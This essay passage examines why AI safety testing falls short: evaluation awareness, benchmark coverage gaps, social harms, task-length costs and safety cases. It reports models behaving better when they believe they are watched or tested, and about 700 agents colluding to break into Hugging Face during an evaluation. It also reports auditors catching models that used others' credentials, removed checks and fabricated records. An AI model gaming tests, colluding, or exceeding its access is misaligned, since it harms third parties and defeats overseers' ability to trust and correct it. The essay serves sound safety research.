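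The King Lear problem remains, and the essay compares it to Volkswagen's programming of engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road could expose this, but evaluators can't responsibly give an AI system a real chance to seize power to see what it does.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test made the models behave better, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

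Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.76 means that a model has a 76% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

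These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found this in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure may not mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

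Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test and in roughly similar real situations. The test checked whether a model respects warnings during a programming task. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

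The models' guesses about what was being tested seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they may have taken the warnings for a trick. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by trusting good results a little less.

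A small experiment found the effect that people usually fear, which is that a model behaves better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said that it was in a benchmark. The same instruction only reduced the previous version's cheating from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

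Telling models that someone may be watching can have a similar effect. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports on a preprint that tested ten models on everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. The average gap in rule-following between the monitored and unmonitored conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The models chose between two written answers, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do with real tools.

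Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is well-behaved if misaligned models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is misaligned, that well-behaved models always pass, and that a misaligned model fails 80% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If it never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises the test three times in four, and always behaves well when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

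Repeating the test 20 times would solve this if recognition varied randomly between attempts, since a misaligned model would almost certainly fail at least once. It would help much less if something in the scenario revealed the test every time. More realistic scenarios are a better remedy, but Infobae reports that OpenAI found a scenario that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

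### Harms that involve a whole society

Social harms would be hard to test for even if no model ever recognised a test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider systems such as the economy. Most safety tests belong to the first layer. A test can show that a model writes convincing false news, and an experiment with readers can show that some of them believe it. Neither shows whether a country's citizens will trust newspapers less in five years.

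Social harms are hard to test in large part because the effects can be small. Suppose that using a chatbot moves one voter in a thousand to a particular party. Among 50 million voters, that is 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But a simple experiment would need almost 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If nearly everyone already uses chatbots, or reads text they produce, researchers may not be able to find a comparison group.

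Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at how often anyone reports on the more measurable social effects. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

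That comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers found many of the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects. But only 8.06% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders seldom have the information to fill that gap.

Difficulty of measurement explains only some of the gaps. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that most of the subjects were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". But developers used to report environmental impact in some detail. The average score for this subject fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Another developer said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. A legal duty to report might fix this, but better methods of measurement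 will not.

Even this study left out effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and the concentration of power, because they depend on how people use the models. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to keep the work manageable, but it means that a study of what evaluators miss also omits the harms that are hardest to measure.

### What existing tests cover

Several researchers have examined which dangers existing benchmarks test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's Code of Practice. They first checked the model against experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. A question could fall into several categories.

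| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |
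| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for falsehoods. The 813 questions that counted as testing for misalignment were mostly about ethical theories, and a misaligned system might answer such questions very well.

The zeros are weak evidence that nobody tests for the missing dangers. More than half of the questions came from a single benchmark that resembles a set of school and professional exams, which nobody would expect to test for collusion. Prandi and colleagues also left out confidential tests by outside organisations, and OpenAI and Anthropic do test whether their models can carry out AI research. The count is still good evidence that developers can't demonstrate safety with general benchmarks.

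*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer picture by reviewing 210 benchmarks designed for safety. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of risks that researchers already understood. Five tested for problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks. Only two were designed to find dangers nobody had anticipated. Only 34% of the benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

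It makes sense for most benchmarks to cover known risks, since people know those are real. But a fixed list of questions can't reveal a danger its designers never thought of, and two benchmarks in 210 is very few.

Most of the benchmarks also treat every failure alike. Yu and colleagues found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. They suggest at least multiplying the failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. For example, one model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests in a test about self-harm and 4.9% in a test about hate speech, or about twice as many. Requests involving hate speech were also almost three times as common in real conversations, which suggests that people would get a harmful answer about six times as often for hate speech as for self-harm.

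Coverage is also uneven in tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates coverage as high for unsafe actions with tools and moderate for deliberate misuse.

### Whether AI safety researchers look under the streetlight

Researchers disagree about where the danger is, and these counts can't settle that because they only show where the tests are. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that most AI safety research resembles the search under the lamp-post. He thinks researchers choose problems they can make progress on, and that these are mostly not the problems likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

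Wentworth explains this partly by which projects survive. Suppose one newcomer works on how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when cameras and other sensors mislead the people watching it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to another field. A second newcomer chooses an easier problem, gets some small results and wins another grant. Over time the field fills with people like him, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth adds that many researchers notice a hard problem, see nowhere to start, turn back to something easier and then find reasons why it matters.

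This account is plausible, and it resembles how tools and past papers keep biologists working on familiar genes. But it only explains how a field *could* neglect important problems. Wentworth accepts that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the important ones. He assumes that most current work doesn't address the important problems, because arguing this project by project would take hundreds of pages.

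His critics reply that experiments on present systems build methods and evidence that theorists can't get any other way. People built telescopes and steam engines before they had good theories of optics and heat. The critics add that it can be hard to tell at the time which work will lead somewhere. Many experts once dismissed early language models as shallow imitations, but making such models larger led to major advances. Theorists also disagree about what the hard problems are, so a researcher who refuses easy work may spend ten years on the wrong one without running an experiment that could reveal her mistake.

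Wentworth answers that useful work should still be relevant after AI systems have changed a great deal. He thinks some research meets this standard, including part of the research on how models work internally, but he fears that it needs much more time than is left.

How long a result will stay useful is a better standard than difficulty. A result about how one model answers one list of harmful questions may be useless within a year, while a method for checking whether models recognise tests could remain useful as the models change. The study of evaluation awareness shows the value of both theory and experiment. Theorists worried about it before any model clearly showed it. Experimenters then measured it in ordinary models and found that it could also make models look worse, which the theory had not led people to expect.

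Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, makes a narrower complaint about evaluations. He often sees proposals that meet none of his four criteria. He thinks an evaluation should measure something rigorously, keep giving information as models improve rather than only when they cross a single threshold, test a clearly worrying ability, and produce results that lead someone to do something useful.

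On this view, being measurable is necessary for a good evaluation but far from enough. A rigorous test of something harmless would not meet Ngo's criteria, nor would a test of something alarming if nobody knew how to respond to the result. Ngo also warns that evaluations are unusually easy to start working on, which can hide how hard they are to do well, though he still wants people to work on them. His criteria seem right for choosing an evaluation, but they can't be used to decide how to divide effort between evaluations and problems that have none.

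Some critics instead object that safety work on present systems gradually becomes ordinary product safety. They argue that charities trying to prevent catastrophes should not pay for this work, because companies already have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots from embarrassing them. If safer products sell better, the work may even speed up the development of dangerous systems. The critics add that an alarming result in an artificial scenario may show only that a model can reason through the story it was given.

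The objection works well against charitable testing for faults that customers would complain about, but less well for hidden faults. A company gains little commercially from discovering that a product that behaves well in tests behaves differently outside them, and the discovery might delay a release. Charities and governments therefore have good reason to fund tests for misalignment, even on systems that companies already sell.

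### Tasks too long to test

Cost can limit even a measure that works well. METR, which produced the estimates of what biology tests cost, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or longer. By May 2026 the strongest model METR had measured had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considered any figure above that unreliable.

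Five tasks are too few to separate strong models, because a weaker model could outscore a stronger one by chance. A model that can do half of all such tasks has a 19% chance of completing at least four of the five, and one that can do 80% of them has a 26% chance of completing three or fewer.

METR could add longer tasks, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. If three people each attempt 30 tasks that take 16 hours each, they need 1,440 hours of skilled work in total. If the tasks take 160 hours each, they need 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. As models improve, the test results matter more, but the test also takes more work.

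Time horizons measure ability, not misalignment, but testing for misalignment has the same costs. A system that works alone for weeks has many chances to go wrong that never arise in an hour-long test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

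OpenAI discovered this danger partly by accident, in a test planned to measure skill rather than behaviour. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown hundreds of agents working together, and the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues counted contained no questions about collusion. The company that the agents attacked was real, which counters the critics' claim that alarming behaviour is only a model playing along with a story.

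Planned tests are still useful, and developers should not wait for accidents. The danger came to light because OpenAI was running large numbers of agents on difficult tasks, which is itself a kind of test. A more open-ended evaluation, with better isolation and closer monitoring, might have revealed the same behaviour without harming another company. But someone would have had to fund that evaluation before anyone could show it was necessary.

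A single incident is also weak evidence of how often similar ones will happen. It may have depended on a particular set of instructions or a fault in the isolation. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many similar evaluations had ended without an attack, and how many attacks nobody had noticed.

### Acting without a good test

Incident reports are most useful for finding dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) notes that several researchers have built lists of risks from databases of real incidents, because lists based on theory or regulation may miss how systems fail in practice. But a report requires someone to notice the harm and connect it with an AI system. Reporting therefore works for a break-in, but works poorly for a slow loss of trust in the news, which has no date and no single cause, and for a misaligned system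 that hides what it does. Incident reports are also unacceptable as the main protection against a disaster that could happen only once.

Theoretical argument can identify such a disaster in advance, for instance by showing that good behaviour under supervision doesn't guarantee good behaviour without it. But it seldom gives a probability that people with different views would accept. It is therefore a good reason to look for evidence or limit what a system can do, but a poor basis for a precise threshold.

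Developers can also present a safety case, which puts the burden on them to show that a system is safe. But a safety case still needs evidence, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which evaluators of misalignment can't assume.

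A safety case can avoid part of this problem by arguing that a system could do little damage even if it were misaligned, because its access is limited and people monitor it. Evaluators can test this more easily, since they can have people or another model act as a misaligned system and see whether the safeguards stop them. The argument still depends on the system being unable to get around the safeguards. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report warns that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, so the argument becomes weaker as models improve.

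The remaining option is to develop the missing test, and some of these tests now look feasible. OpenAI has given AI auditors a large amount of computing power to search for failures, and Infobae reports that the auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work and fabricating records. Such an auditor can look for many sorts of misbehaviour, so it can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But it may share blind spots with the models it audits, and if it finds nothing, that is again only weak evidence of safety.

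To test for social harms, researchers may need a long-running survey, or a rule that gives them access to data on how people use AI systems. Governments would need to start collecting such data before a harm becomes obvious, because nobody can later measure what people believed before they used the systems.
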